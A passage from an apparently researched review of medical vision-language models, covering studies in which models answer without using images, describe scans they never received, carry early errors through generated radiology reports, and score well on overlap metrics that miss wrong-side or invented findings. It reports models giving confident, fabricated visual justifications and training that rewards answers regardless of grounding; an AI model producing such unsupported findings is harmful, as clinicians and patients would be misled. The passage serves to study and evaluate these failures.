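*Beyond Accuracy* mainly examines a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, and software rewards those whose final choice matches the reference. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There* explains that a correct answer gets the same reward whether it came from the image or from the wording of the question.

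The researchers compared Qwen2.5-VL with two versions that another team had trained in this way. One had practised on about 23,000 medical questions without images, and the other on questions with images from PMC-VQA. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four datasets. Two of the datasets gave the most striking results:

| Dataset and model | Right image | Gray square | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|
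| PathVQA, base model | 62% | 48% | 62% |
| PathVQA, trained on text | 56% | 52% | 65% |
| PathVQA, trained with images | 60% | 48% | 56% |
| PMC-VQA, base model | 50% | 29% | 25% |
| PMC-VQA, trained on text | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| PMC-VQA, trained with images | 57% | 48% | 44% |

On PathVQA, the model trained on text scored nine points higher with the wrong images than with the right ones. This is the study's most quoted result, but it comes from only 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the visual reliance score runs from −0.21 to 0.05, so the true value could be zero or slightly positive. PathVQA also has many poor reference answers. A safer reading is that none of the three models measurably benefited from having the right PathVQA image instead of a random one.

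On PMC-VQA, training with images raised accuracy by 7 points when questions were paired with the correct image and by 19 points when they were paired with a wrong one. The model had trained on questions from the same dataset, and much of what it learned evidently worked regardless of which image came with the question.

In a July 2026 follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues found stronger evidence for the same point. They tested the same three models with more kinds of altered input, including a prompt with no image. Across the four datasets, the base model scored 56.5% with images and 34.5% without them. The version trained with images scored 58.8% with them and 54.8% without. Training added about 2 points to accuracy with images, which was not statistically significant, and about 20 points to accuracy without them.

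The score depends heavily on what replaces the image. The model trained with images scored 46.3% when given a gray square, more than 8 points lower than with no image. The two papers also define the same terms differently. In the July paper, "shuffled" means the researchers cut the correct image into small patches and scrambled them, and "image sensitivity" is the share of answers that stay the same, so a low value is now better.

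The July study also replaced images with close lookalikes, found by comparing image vectors from a general-purpose encoder. The models' scores fell by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. The contrast probably overstates the difference in grounding. The team used the same method to collect image pairs for training, and those pairs had an average similarity of 0.967 and a highest similarity of 1.00, the maximum possible. Medical datasets often have several questions about one image, so some lookalikes may have been nearly identical to the original. In those cases, a model that read both images correctly should still give the same answer.

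### Asking about findings that are absent

Removing or swapping images does not detect a model that uses the image but tends to agree with whatever the question suggests. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProbMed, a test for this tendency with 57,132 yes-or-no questions about 6,303 images, mostly X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. ProbMed pairs each question about a finding that is present in an image with one about a randomly chosen finding that is absent. The model gets credit only if it answers yes to the first and no to the second.

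GPT-4o got 76.3% of the individual questions right but only 55.6% under the paired rule, which requires both answers in a pair to be right. LLaVA-Med v1.5 fell from 68.4% to 40.2%. Much of this drop is expected because a model that gets each question right with probability a, with independent errors, gets both right with probability a². For GPT-4o that is 0.763² = 0.58, so its score would have dropped almost as far without any tendency to agree.

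The results for each type of question are better evidence. GPT-4o recognized the type of scan in 97.0% of pairs, but it scored only 29.3% on specific findings and 24.1% on the position of a finding. Random answers would score 35.7% and 36.5%. LLaVA-Med v1.5 did worse on both, with 21.9% and 11.7%. A model can score below chance on pairs only if it gives the same answer to both questions too often. A model that always answers yes gets half of the individual questions right but none of the pairs. The first version of LLaVA, LLaVA-Med's base model, came close to this, scoring 0.35% on findings.

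Yan and colleagues also sorted the errors of Gemini Pro, Google's general-purpose model at the time, and found that 77% of its errors on position pairs came from accepting a false location. If a radiologist had asked this model whether an opacity was in the right lower lobe, it would often have answered yes even when the opacity was elsewhere.

### Whether newer models do better

Developers can fairly object that these are old models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Gu and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5. They also found that accuracy under stress improved modestly from one generation to the next.

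The counts in *Mirage* give some support to the objection. On MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49% right without images and 66% with them. Gemini 3 Pro, its successor, got 38% and 78%. The image was worth 17 points to the older model and 40 points to the newer one, and the results on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, show a similar change. Refusals could explain part of the lower score without images, but not the higher score with them. (Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without images always exceeded the gain from adding them. These counts for Gemini 3 Pro do not fit that statement, perhaps because they come from separate runs.)

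GPT-5.1, released about a year after GPT-4o's successors began to appear, shows less of this, and its pattern on both benchmarks was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of these studies tested MedGemma or the general-purpose models of late 2026, so a developer who wants to use one of those would have to repeat the tests.

Models have become better at using images, but they still describe images that do not exist. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture and sent them without one. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and their variants confidently described visual details in more than 60% of cases on average. The rate for most models was between 90% and 100% when prompts included the extra instructions that testers commonly add.

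### Explanations of things the model did not see

These descriptions matter because users may take them as the reason for the answer. In the Italian study, GPT-5-mini had to identify round shadows on a chest X-ray. With the real image, it correctly named them as ECG electrodes stuck to the patient's skin. With a blank image, it gave the same answer and supported it by describing shadows that were "regularly distributed" and lay outside the lung. In another case, it correctly diagnosed a complete heart block and described the heart rhythm on an ECG trace it had never received.

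Gu and colleagues found the same problem when they checked explanations by hand. The models justified some correct answers with visual features that were not in the image. When a model misread the image at the start, it tended to build on the mistake in its later reasoning instead of correcting it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also lowered accuracy on VQA-RAD and the NEJM questions for every model except o4-mini, so a longer explanation did not indicate a better answer.

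Zafar and colleagues tried to measure the problem on a larger scale in *Beyond Accuracy*. Their software searched each explanation for claims about the picture that were not in the question, and found them in 68% to 74% of responses. Their "hallucinated visual reasoning rate" is the share of responses that made such a claim but had the same final answer with a random image. It was 38% for the base model, 40% for the version trained on text and 43% for the version trained with images. The name is misleading, because a description can be true of the right image even if the answer would have been the same with another. The rate measures how often the explanation may not have affected the answer, and only some of those explanations describe the image falsely.

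In one example, the researchers asked "Is the liver normal?" and supplied a chest X-ray in place of the abdominal CT scan. The model trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, but then made the plainly false claim that the liver appeared normal in size and shape. The model trained with images answered that it could not tell. This second model had the lowest image sensitivity of the three overall, so even a model that often gives the same answer regardless of the image can sometimes detect that the image is wrong.

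A multiple-choice score does not measure the quality of such descriptions, but in a radiology report the description is what the doctor reads. A prompt such as "Describe this chest X-ray" also has no options to compare and no question that hints at the finding, although a note about the patient's symptoms may still hint at it. Points a model earned from the wording of a test are therefore a poor guide to how well it will write a report.

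Asadi and colleagues came close to testing this when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose images that they had not supplied. They made each request 200 times for five types of image, including chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of skin. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together were more common than either. These included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a photograph of a mole failed to upload, the patient could receive a detailed description of a cancer, with nothing in the text to show that the model had no picture.

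## How false statements enter a generated report

In a hypothetical case, a model must write a report from one chest X-ray, with no clinical notes or earlier scans. The image shows a small pleural effusion on the left. The model has written a correct sentence about the heart and has begun the next one with "There is". The next token determines whether that sentence will report an effusion ("a") or deny one ("no").

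Suppose that after "There is", the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of zero it writes "no", and the doctor reads "There is no pleural effusion", the same sentence the model would have written if the probability of "no" had been 0.99. A classifier would have returned the 0.4, and a hospital could have set its alarm threshold low enough to flag the case.

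With v for the image, q for the prompt and y_<t for the tokens before position t, the formula given earlier for the probability of a whole text becomes

p(y | v, q) = ∏ₜ p(y_t | y_<t, v, q)

The 0.6 for "no" is one factor in this product.

### Why likely wording can be false

Developers train report-writing models on images paired with radiologists' reports. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss

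L = −Σₜ log p(y_t | y_<t, v, q)

where y is now the radiologist's report. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word the radiologist wrote. Truth matters only indirectly, because a model that detects the effusion can better predict that the radiologist mentioned it.

Every token has the same weight in this sum, regardless of its medical importance. Suppose a model gets better at imitating radiologists' style, and the probability of each of 60 ordinary tokens rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The loss falls by 60 × ln(0.6/0.5) ≈ 10.9. If the model instead learns which side the fluid is on, the probability of the single word "left" might rise from 0.5 to 0.99, and the loss falls by only ln(0.99/0.5) ≈ 0.7. The improvement in style reduces the loss about sixteen times as much, although a doctor would care far more about the side.

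When the model can't tell whether fluid is present, its best prediction matches the frequencies in its training data. If 85% of comparable reports continue with "no", the loss is lowest when the model gives "no" a probability of 0.85. That estimate is sensible, but at a temperature of zero the model writes "no" every time it faces such a case.

### How an early error affects later sentences

During training, a model learns to predict each word of a report from the radiologist's preceding words, but when it writes a report, it predicts each word from its own preceding words, including any mistakes. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, cite earlier work in which Yasuhide Miura and colleagues blame this mismatch for reports that mention conditions the patient doesn't have and miss ones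 the patient does have.

In the invented case, falsely denying an effusion makes the model more likely to write "No acute disease" as its impression, because the impressions in training reports usually agree with the findings above them. The model writes the impression last, so an error anywhere in the findings can affect it.

Studies of text-only models show the effect more directly. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then supported with further false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had generated the claims to fit the answer they had already given, even though they could identify many of them as false.

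Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked successive claims in long answers from Qwen3 models. After an unsupported claim, the next claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. Difficult topics could explain some of this by causing several errors at once. To reduce that problem, Chakrabarti compared claims only within answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones. In a further experiment, software used a stronger model to detect risky steps and adjusted the word probabilities there. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%, which suggests that errors help cause later ones.

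On one set of questions, the rate of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end for the smallest Qwen3 model, and from 11% to about 28% for the largest. The largest model deteriorated faster but was much more accurate throughout, so the figures support a narrower claim than Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable.

A report-writing model can use the image at every step, which may stop some errors from spreading. But Gu and colleagues saw models build on an initial misreading of a medical image.

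### Twenty statements, each 95% likely to be right

In the earlier illustration, each statement had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent. For a report of 20 statements instead of ten, the chance that everything is correct is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So about 64% of reports contain at least one error, and the average report contains 20 × 0.05 = 1.

In practice, errors cluster, because one blurred or unusual image can cause several. Suppose 80% of X-rays are easy, with each statement 99% likely to be right, and 20% are hard, with each statement 79% likely to be right. The average is still 95%, but the chance of an entirely correct report is now

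0.8 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.2 × 0.79²⁰ ≈ 0.66

The average number of errors per report hasn't changed, but fewer reports contain errors, and those reports have about three each instead of about one and a half. This is better for a hospital that can identify the hard X-rays and have a radiologist write those reports from scratch, but worse for a patient with a hard X-ray, whose report may be wrong about several things at once.

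Snowballing begins only after a first error, so it adds errors only to reports that already have one. If each statement has a 5% chance of being wrong until the first error, the chance of a perfect report stays at 36%. With Chakrabarti's ratio of 1.71 between neighbouring statements, the average number of errors per report would rise only from 1 to about 1.03. At this level of accuracy, a misread image would do more damage than errors spreading from one sentence to the next, unless a single early mistake affected many later sentences.

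### Rare findings

Suppose that 2% of patients have a certain finding, such as a small lung nodule. A model detects it in 90% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly finds nothing in 95% of those who do not (its specificity). Among 10,000 patients, 200 have the nodule and the model flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which is 490 people. The share of flags that are correct is

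180 / (180 + 490) ≈ 0.27

A classifier has the same problem, but its flag can come with a number and a known error rate, whereas the sentence "There is a nodule in the right upper lobe" reads as an observation. For 90% of such sentences to be true, the model would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

The model could also write whichever statement is more probable. Only 27% of flagged patients have a nodule, so "no nodule" is more likely to be true even for them. A model with well-calibrated probabilities that always chose the likelier statement would therefore never report a nodule on this evidence. It would make 200 errors, all omissions, while reporting every flag would cause 510 errors (490 false findings and 20 omissions). Choosing the likelier statement causes fewer errors but makes the reports useless for finding nodules. Real images provide evidence of varying strength rather than a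 simple flag, so such a model would still report obvious nodules. A radiologist who was unsure could write "possible nodule" and recommend a CT scan.

*Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (2023) describes RadTex, a report-writing model whose results fit the calculation. The more often a condition appeared in the training data, the more often RadTex was right when it reported that condition. RadTex may have learned common conditions better, but the same pattern would appear even if its sensitivity and specificity were equal for all conditions.

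### Choosing what to mention

A classifier that covers 14 conditions outputs a result for each one on every image. A report-writing model generates text token by token, and those tokens determine which conditions the report mentions and when it ends, because the end of the text is also a token with a probability. If a report omits a finding, the model may not have detected it, or the image vectors may have contained it but another subject, or the end of the report, was a more likely continuation.

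Training reports are inconsistent about which normal findings they mention. *SemEnrich* (2026) presents software that adds normal findings that radiologists appear to have left out. It added at least one to 58.8% of the training reports in MIMIC-CXR, most often a normal heart size (22.0% of reports) or the absence of bone abnormalities (21.8%). These figures are the software's estimates, but they show why a model cannot learn that an omitted finding always means the same thing. If a generated report does not mention the heart, the reader can't tell whether the model classified it as normal or did not assess it.

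Stock phrases can lead a model to report that something is normal whether or not the image supports it. For example, "No pleural effusion or pneumothorax" rules out two separate findings in one common phrase. Once a model has written "No pleural effusion or", it is likely to add "pneumothorax" even if the image shows one, unless the visual evidence is strong enough to outweigh the familiar wording.

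In the extreme case, a model repeats an entire stock report. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) tested models that write reports on chest CT scans. CT-CHAT produced an identical report describing a completely normal chest for 452 of 1,564 scans, or 28.9%. Another model, SAMF, repeated a normal report for 20.8%. Some of those scans may have been normal, so the repeated reports were not necessarily all wrong. But the most common report by radiologists made up only about 2% of the collection, which suggests that the models were defaulting to a normal report.

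### The types of error

Suppose the correct description is "Small left pleural effusion", the patient has no pneumothorax, and the model has no earlier scan. The main types of error would look like this:

| Type of error | Generated text | Would yes-or-no labels reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| False finding | "Small left pneumothorax" in addition to the effusion | Yes, if pneumothorax is on the list |
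| Missed finding | "No pleural effusion", or no mention of it | Yes |
| Wrong side or place | "Small right pleural effusion" | No |
| Wrong severity | "Large left pleural effusion" | No |
| False comparison | "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged" | No |

Errors of side, location and severity often involve only one word. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) used software to create artificial errors in reports on PET/CT scans, which combine images of body structure and metabolism. The software swapped words such as "left" and "right", "upper" and "lower", or "markedly" and "mildly". For each of these three kinds of word, about half of the report conclusions contained at least one, and usually only one.

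Real errors do not always fit one row of the table. In *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models*, Das, Sakib and Ahmed (2025) showed six general-purpose AI systems an X-ray with moderate to large effusions on both sides. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash described them correctly. Grok 3 reported a large effusion on the right only, Copilot and Perplexity reported one on the left only, and Claude Sonnet 4 reported none. The three one-sided answers each contain a true finding and an omission. One X-ray is not enough to rank the systems, but it shows that they can fail in different ways on the same image.

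*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors by their likely effect on care. The worst category includes inventing disease on a normal image and describing an image on the basis of an earlier error. Omissions are in the second category, and wrong size or location is in the third. This order is reasonable on average, but there are exceptions. For example, if a doctor is about to drain an effusion, naming the wrong side could be more dangerous than inventing a minor abnormality.

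*HalluCXR* (2026) found at least one severe hallucination in 36.4% to 80.2% of chest X-ray outputs, depending on the model. The lowest rate is for BiomedCLIP, which does not generate text, so the range for models that do starts somewhat higher. A language model assigned the severity grades. Its grades were within one level of human annotators' grades in 97.1% of the cases checked, but a one-level difference can decide whether a hallucination counts as severe.

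### Comparisons with scans the model never saw

False comparisons are the clearest case of copying from training reports. Radiologists routinely compare an X-ray with the patient's previous one and write that the heart is "unchanged" or a shadow has "worsened". A model trained on these reports but shown only the current image learns to write such comparisons without seeing the evidence for them. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) points out that these statements were appropriate in the original reports but become hallucinations when the earlier scans are missing.

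Ramesh and colleagues found that 76.3% of MIMIC-CXR reports contain at least one of 18 keywords linked to comparisons, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "prior". *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering* (2026) treats a similar figure as the share of reports that refer to earlier exams. That is probably an overestimate, since the keyword "change" also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine". Even so, comparisons are very common in the training data.

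Ramesh and colleagues give examples of unsupported comparisons made by three systems from that period. One of them, CXR-RePaiR, selects whole reports or sentences that radiologists have already written, by matching their vectors to the image's vector. Next-token generation therefore cannot be the only cause, since CXR-RePaiR does not generate text that way.

An experiment with RadTex gives stronger evidence that the training text causes these errors. Hallucinated references to earlier scans appeared in 43.0% of RadTex's reports. When the researchers removed sentences mentioning earlier scans from the training reports and retrained the model, these hallucinations fell by 99.8%.

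Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, measured how often a newer model built on Llama 2 referred to earlier exams. A keyword search found such references in 51.6% of its reports. Radiology experts found them in 33% of its reports on 33 patients. The keyword search tends to overcount, but the expert sample is small, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 33%. Some prompts mentioned an earlier exam, but the model never saw the images from it.

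Even if a comparison of this kind happens to be true, and the heart really is unchanged, it is still a hallucination because nothing in the model's input supports it. It can also hide information, since "cardiac size is unchanged" does not tell the reader whether the heart is normal or enlarged, as Banerjee and colleagues note. Wrongly describing a condition as stable can delay treatment, and wrongly describing it as worsening can lead to an unnecessary procedure.

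Newer systems can accept earlier scans, which removes the most obvious cause of false statements, but other errors remain. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a case in which the models had both current and earlier X-rays of a patient with pneumonia-like shadowing. Harrison.Rad and GPT-5.4 described the worsening correctly. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly reported an enlarged heart, while Claude Opus 4.7 missed a large effusion and reported nonexistent catheters on both sides. This is a single case from a report on the developer's own product, so it is weak evidence about which model is best.

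### A lower bound on generation errors

The mechanisms so far concern particular training data and habits of wording. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result that links a model's rate of false output to its ability to tell valid statements from false ones. The result extends a theorem from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

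A finite set of plausible texts consists of valid texts V and errors E. The training data contain only valid texts. The model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and its generation error, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.

Now turn the model into a judge of validity. Half of the test items are texts from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random from E, each with the same chance. The judge accepts a text as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of items it judges wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The theorem is

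err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. If the judge is wrong on 10% of items, |V|/|E| is 0.01, and δ is 0.02, then the model must produce errors at least 17% of the time.

The proof covers the judge's two kinds of mistake. If the judge accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. The text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the test. If the judge rejects valid texts, the model gives each of them a probability no higher than the threshold. But a well-calibrated model must give about as much total probability to texts below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E|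 of this total, so the rest must go to false texts.

The factor of 2 depends on there being many ways to be wrong. For questions with C options, exactly one of them right and no way to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

where opt is the lowest error rate that any judge of this type can achieve with the given family of models. With two options the factor is 1, and with five it is 1.6. This fits the contrast between closed questions and free text, where the number of possible false statements is enormous.

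The theorem concerns judging whether a complete text is valid, whereas a chest X-ray classifier labels whether an image shows an effusion. A developer therefore can't insert MedGemma's macro F1 into the formula, and the theorem doesn't show that a model with good label scores must write poor reports. The theorem also gives only a minimum for generation errors, so a model could judge validity perfectly and still generate more errors than that minimum.

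Medical reports do not fully meet the theorem's assumptions. Radiologists make mistakes, so the training data contain errors, which Kalai and colleagues expect to raise error rates. The theorem also treats a text with one falsehood the same as a text with ten. Finally, it assumes that the prompt and the response are enough to decide whether the response is valid. This fails for false comparisons, because whether "unchanged" is true depends on an earlier scan that is not in the prompt.

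The bound is also uninformative when δ is large. Ordinary likelihood training tends to keep δ small, because if δ were large, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the loss further. Later training can increase δ. In the *Nature* version of *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) state that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated, with a large δ. Hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can answer "I don't know", which the theorem counts as valid.

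Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom abstain when unsure because most tests give no credit for it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares these tests to a multiple-choice exam, in which guessing may earn a point that leaving a blank cannot. In the *Nature* paper's test, Gemini 3 Pro answered each short factual question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Its wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who compared only accuracy would have chosen the version that gave more wrong answers.

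Most of the fixed-answer medical tests described earlier also give no credit for uncertainty. But abstaining is harder in a radiology report than in a quiz. If a model leaves out a nodule it is unsure about, the report may contain no false statement, but the doctor will probably assume the lungs are clear. To abstain safely, the model would have to state that it could not rule out a nodule.

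## How the accuracy of generated text is measured

Radiologists can measure how often such errors occur by comparing generated reports with the images, but their time is expensive. Most developers instead use software to compare each generated report with a reference report, the one a radiologist originally wrote for that image. This software works only with text, so it treats the reference as correct and complete.

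Suppose the reference reads "Small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax". One model puts the effusion on the wrong side, a second wrongly reports a pneumothorax, and a third is right but uses different words. The scores below follow from the published formulas, assuming the software interprets each sentence correctly. A perfect score is 1 on every measure.

| Generated sentence | BLEU | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | CRIMSON |
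|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Small left pleural effusion and pneumothorax | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
| Small left pleural fluid, no collapsed lung | 0 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the sentence about fluid and a collapsed lung is correct, but BLEU, ROUGE-L and RadGraph F1 all rank it last. Real reports are longer, so one word changes their scores less, but the same problems still affect them.

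### Shared words

BLEU, a measure from machine translation, finds what share of the single words in the generated text also occur in the reference, and does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the fourth root of the product and lowers the result if the generated text is too short. For the sentence with the wrong side,

BLEU = (5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.54

The text with the invented pneumothorax gives the same four shares. The correct paraphrase has no four-word sequence in common with the reference, so it scores zero.

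ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Five of the six words match in each of the false sentences. BERTScore compares vectors for the words instead of the words themselves, which helps it match synonyms. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which can score high on BERTScore and low on BLEU. The review also warns that BERTScore may reward plausible statements that are false.

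A developer can also train a model to do well on word overlap. Google rewarded MedGemma 1.5 for its ROUGE-L score while training it to write diagnoses from microscope slides, and then tested it with ROUGE-L. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, it scored 49.4 out of 100, compared with 2.2 for MedGemma 1 and 13.9 for Gemini 3 Flash. Version 1.5 was also trained on whole slides, so it probably reads them better, but the score doesn't show how much of the gain came from that and how much from learning how pathologists phrase a diagnosis. Google defends ROUGE-L by citing earlier work in which its scores agreed well with pathologists' grades on this task.

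### Labels extracted from the text

To compute CheXbert F1, software runs the CheXbert labeler on the generated and reference reports, then uses the F1 formula from classification to score how well the labels match. Most developers report an average over all 14 conditions or over five, but the choice of five varies. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* lists the same five as Google's X-ray tests, while *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces atelectasis and cardiomegaly with pneumothorax and pneumonia.

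This measure allows any paraphrase the labeler recognizes. Like the labels, it doesn't cover side, size or any finding outside the list. The labeler may also do worse on reports from other hospitals. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports that the labeler performed unevenly on the study's own X-ray collection and introduces a second labeler.

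### Entities and relations

RadGraph F1 captures more detail. A program called RadGraph turns each report into a graph whose nodes are entities (words for body parts or observations) and whose edges are relations between them. Each entity has a type, which for an observation includes whether it is present, absent or uncertain. According to *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*, RadGraph F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for entities that match in text and type and one for matching relations.

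The reference in the example has five entities: "small", "left", "pleural", "effusion" and "pneumothorax", the last marked as absent. It has three relations: "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and the effusion is located at "pleural". If a model writes "right" instead of "left", four of the five entities and two of the three relations still match:

entity F1 = 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.80

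relation F1 = 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) ≈ 0.67

RadGraph F1 = (0.80 + 0.67) / 2 ≈ 0.73

A score based only on entities would be 0.80, although the side is wrong.

The text with the invented pneumothorax scores even higher, at 0.90, because the error changes only one entity's type, from absent to present, and leaves all three relations intact. The correct paraphrase scores 0.42 because "fluid" does not match "effusion" and "collapsed lung" does not match "pneumothorax".

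To address the weakness in handling left and right, *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) adds a score that compares only the parts of the two graphs that concern side.

Papers also compute "RadGraph F1" differently. *Libra* (2024) describes a variant that matches each entity by its text, its type and whether it has any relation. The sentence with the wrong side would score 0.80 under this variant instead of 0.73. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a newer extraction program and what it calls the partial variant. A difference of a few points between two papers may therefore come from the software.

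### Counting errors

RadCliQ estimates how many errors a radiologist would find. It is a weighted sum of other scores. The version on the public leaderboard *ReXrank* (2024) combines BLEU, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and the similarity of the CheXbert labels. Researchers chose the weights by fitting the formula to radiologists' error counts. This can give each score a sensible weight, but RadCliQ still contains no information about a report beyond what those scores measure.

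Newer measures use an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades another model's text. The judge reads both reports and lists the findings that match and the errors. *GREEN* (2024) introduced an open judge with fewer than 7 billion parameters. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives the formula:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

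In the sentence that puts the effusion on the wrong side, a judge might count one match (no pneumothorax) and one error (the side), for a score of 0.50. If the judge also gave credit for noticing the effusion, the score would be 0.67. The invented pneumothorax also counts as one error, although it would usually be more dangerous than the wrong side.

CRIMSON weights errors by their importance. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, describe how GPT-5.2 gives each abnormal finding a weight of 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it affects treatment but is not urgent, 0.25 if it has little effect, and 0 if it is expected at the patient's age. A match with a serious mistake about side or size gets partial credit. If the effusion has a weight of 0.5, reporting it on the wrong side gives

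0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25

out of a possible 0.5, so the score is 0.50. An invented urgent pneumothorax subtracts 1 from the credit, and the score becomes negative. CRIMSON ignores normal findings because radiologists differ in which ones they write down. A report that merely describes a normal chest scores 0 if the reference contains a significant abnormality.

Baharoon and colleagues also built a test of 30 cases for which three chest radiologists had agreed on how the candidate reports should rank. CRIMSON passed all 30, GREEN passed 10 and RadGraph F1 passed 5. GREEN passed all three cases about location, while RadGraph F1 failed them all. The same team designed both the test and CRIMSON around the same principles, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how CRIMSON would do elsewhere. The older measures' failures are more informative because they show specific errors that a developer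 using those measures would miss.

Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, compared reports on 150 X-rays by MAIRA-2, a report-writing model from Microsoft, with an empty report that contained no findings. Counting ties as half a win, the empty report scored higher 90.7% of the time on BERTScore, 54.7% on CRIMSON, 21.0% on CheXbert F1, 10.7% on GREEN and 6.7% on RadGraph F1. Unlike BERTScore's result, CRIMSON's is partly intentional, since under its rules an empty report is correct for a normal chest and beats a report with more errors than correct findings.

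### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers usually judge a measure by whether it ranks reports as radiologists do. The common statistic is Kendall's τ, which without ties is

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

A τ of 0 means chance-level agreement, and a τ of 0.5 means that the measure orders three quarters of the pairs the same way the radiologists do.

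Much of the evidence comes from ReXVal, a dataset that Feiyang Yu and colleagues published in 2023. It contains 50 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each with a reference report and four candidate reports. Six radiologists counted each candidate's false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severities, unsupported comparisons and missing comparisons. *Faithful AI in Medicine* reports that BLEU and the label-based F1 agreed poorly with the radiologists, while BERTScore and RadGraph F1 agreed more closely. The team then developed RadCliQ, which agreed more closely still.

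The candidates in ReXVal are real reports on other patients, not AI output. The researchers chose each one because it scored highly on BLEU, BERTScore, CheXbert similarity or RadGraph F1. *RaTEScore* (2024) adds that the error counts weight all six error types equally and are not adjusted for a report's length.

Schwartz and colleagues found that the length of a report alone correlated with its number of errors (τ = 0.55), presumably because a longer report has room for more of them. A measure that only gives lower scores to longer reports can therefore appear to detect bad ones. To avoid this, they compared only candidate reports for the same X-ray and counted only false findings and omissions.

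Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, tested the measures on real model output. One model wrote ten reports for each of 97 X-rays, and radiologists judged them against the images. A report was acceptable only if everything clinically relevant in it was correct. The table shows their results next to the two analyses of ReXVal:

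| Measure | ReXVal, different X-rays (τ) | ReXVal, same X-ray (τ) | Model reports against images (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.13 to 0.52 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.54 to 0.67 | 0.00 | not tested |
| BERTScore | 0.46 to 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| CheXbert F1 | 0.18 to 0.46 | 0.15 | −0.13 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.41 to 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
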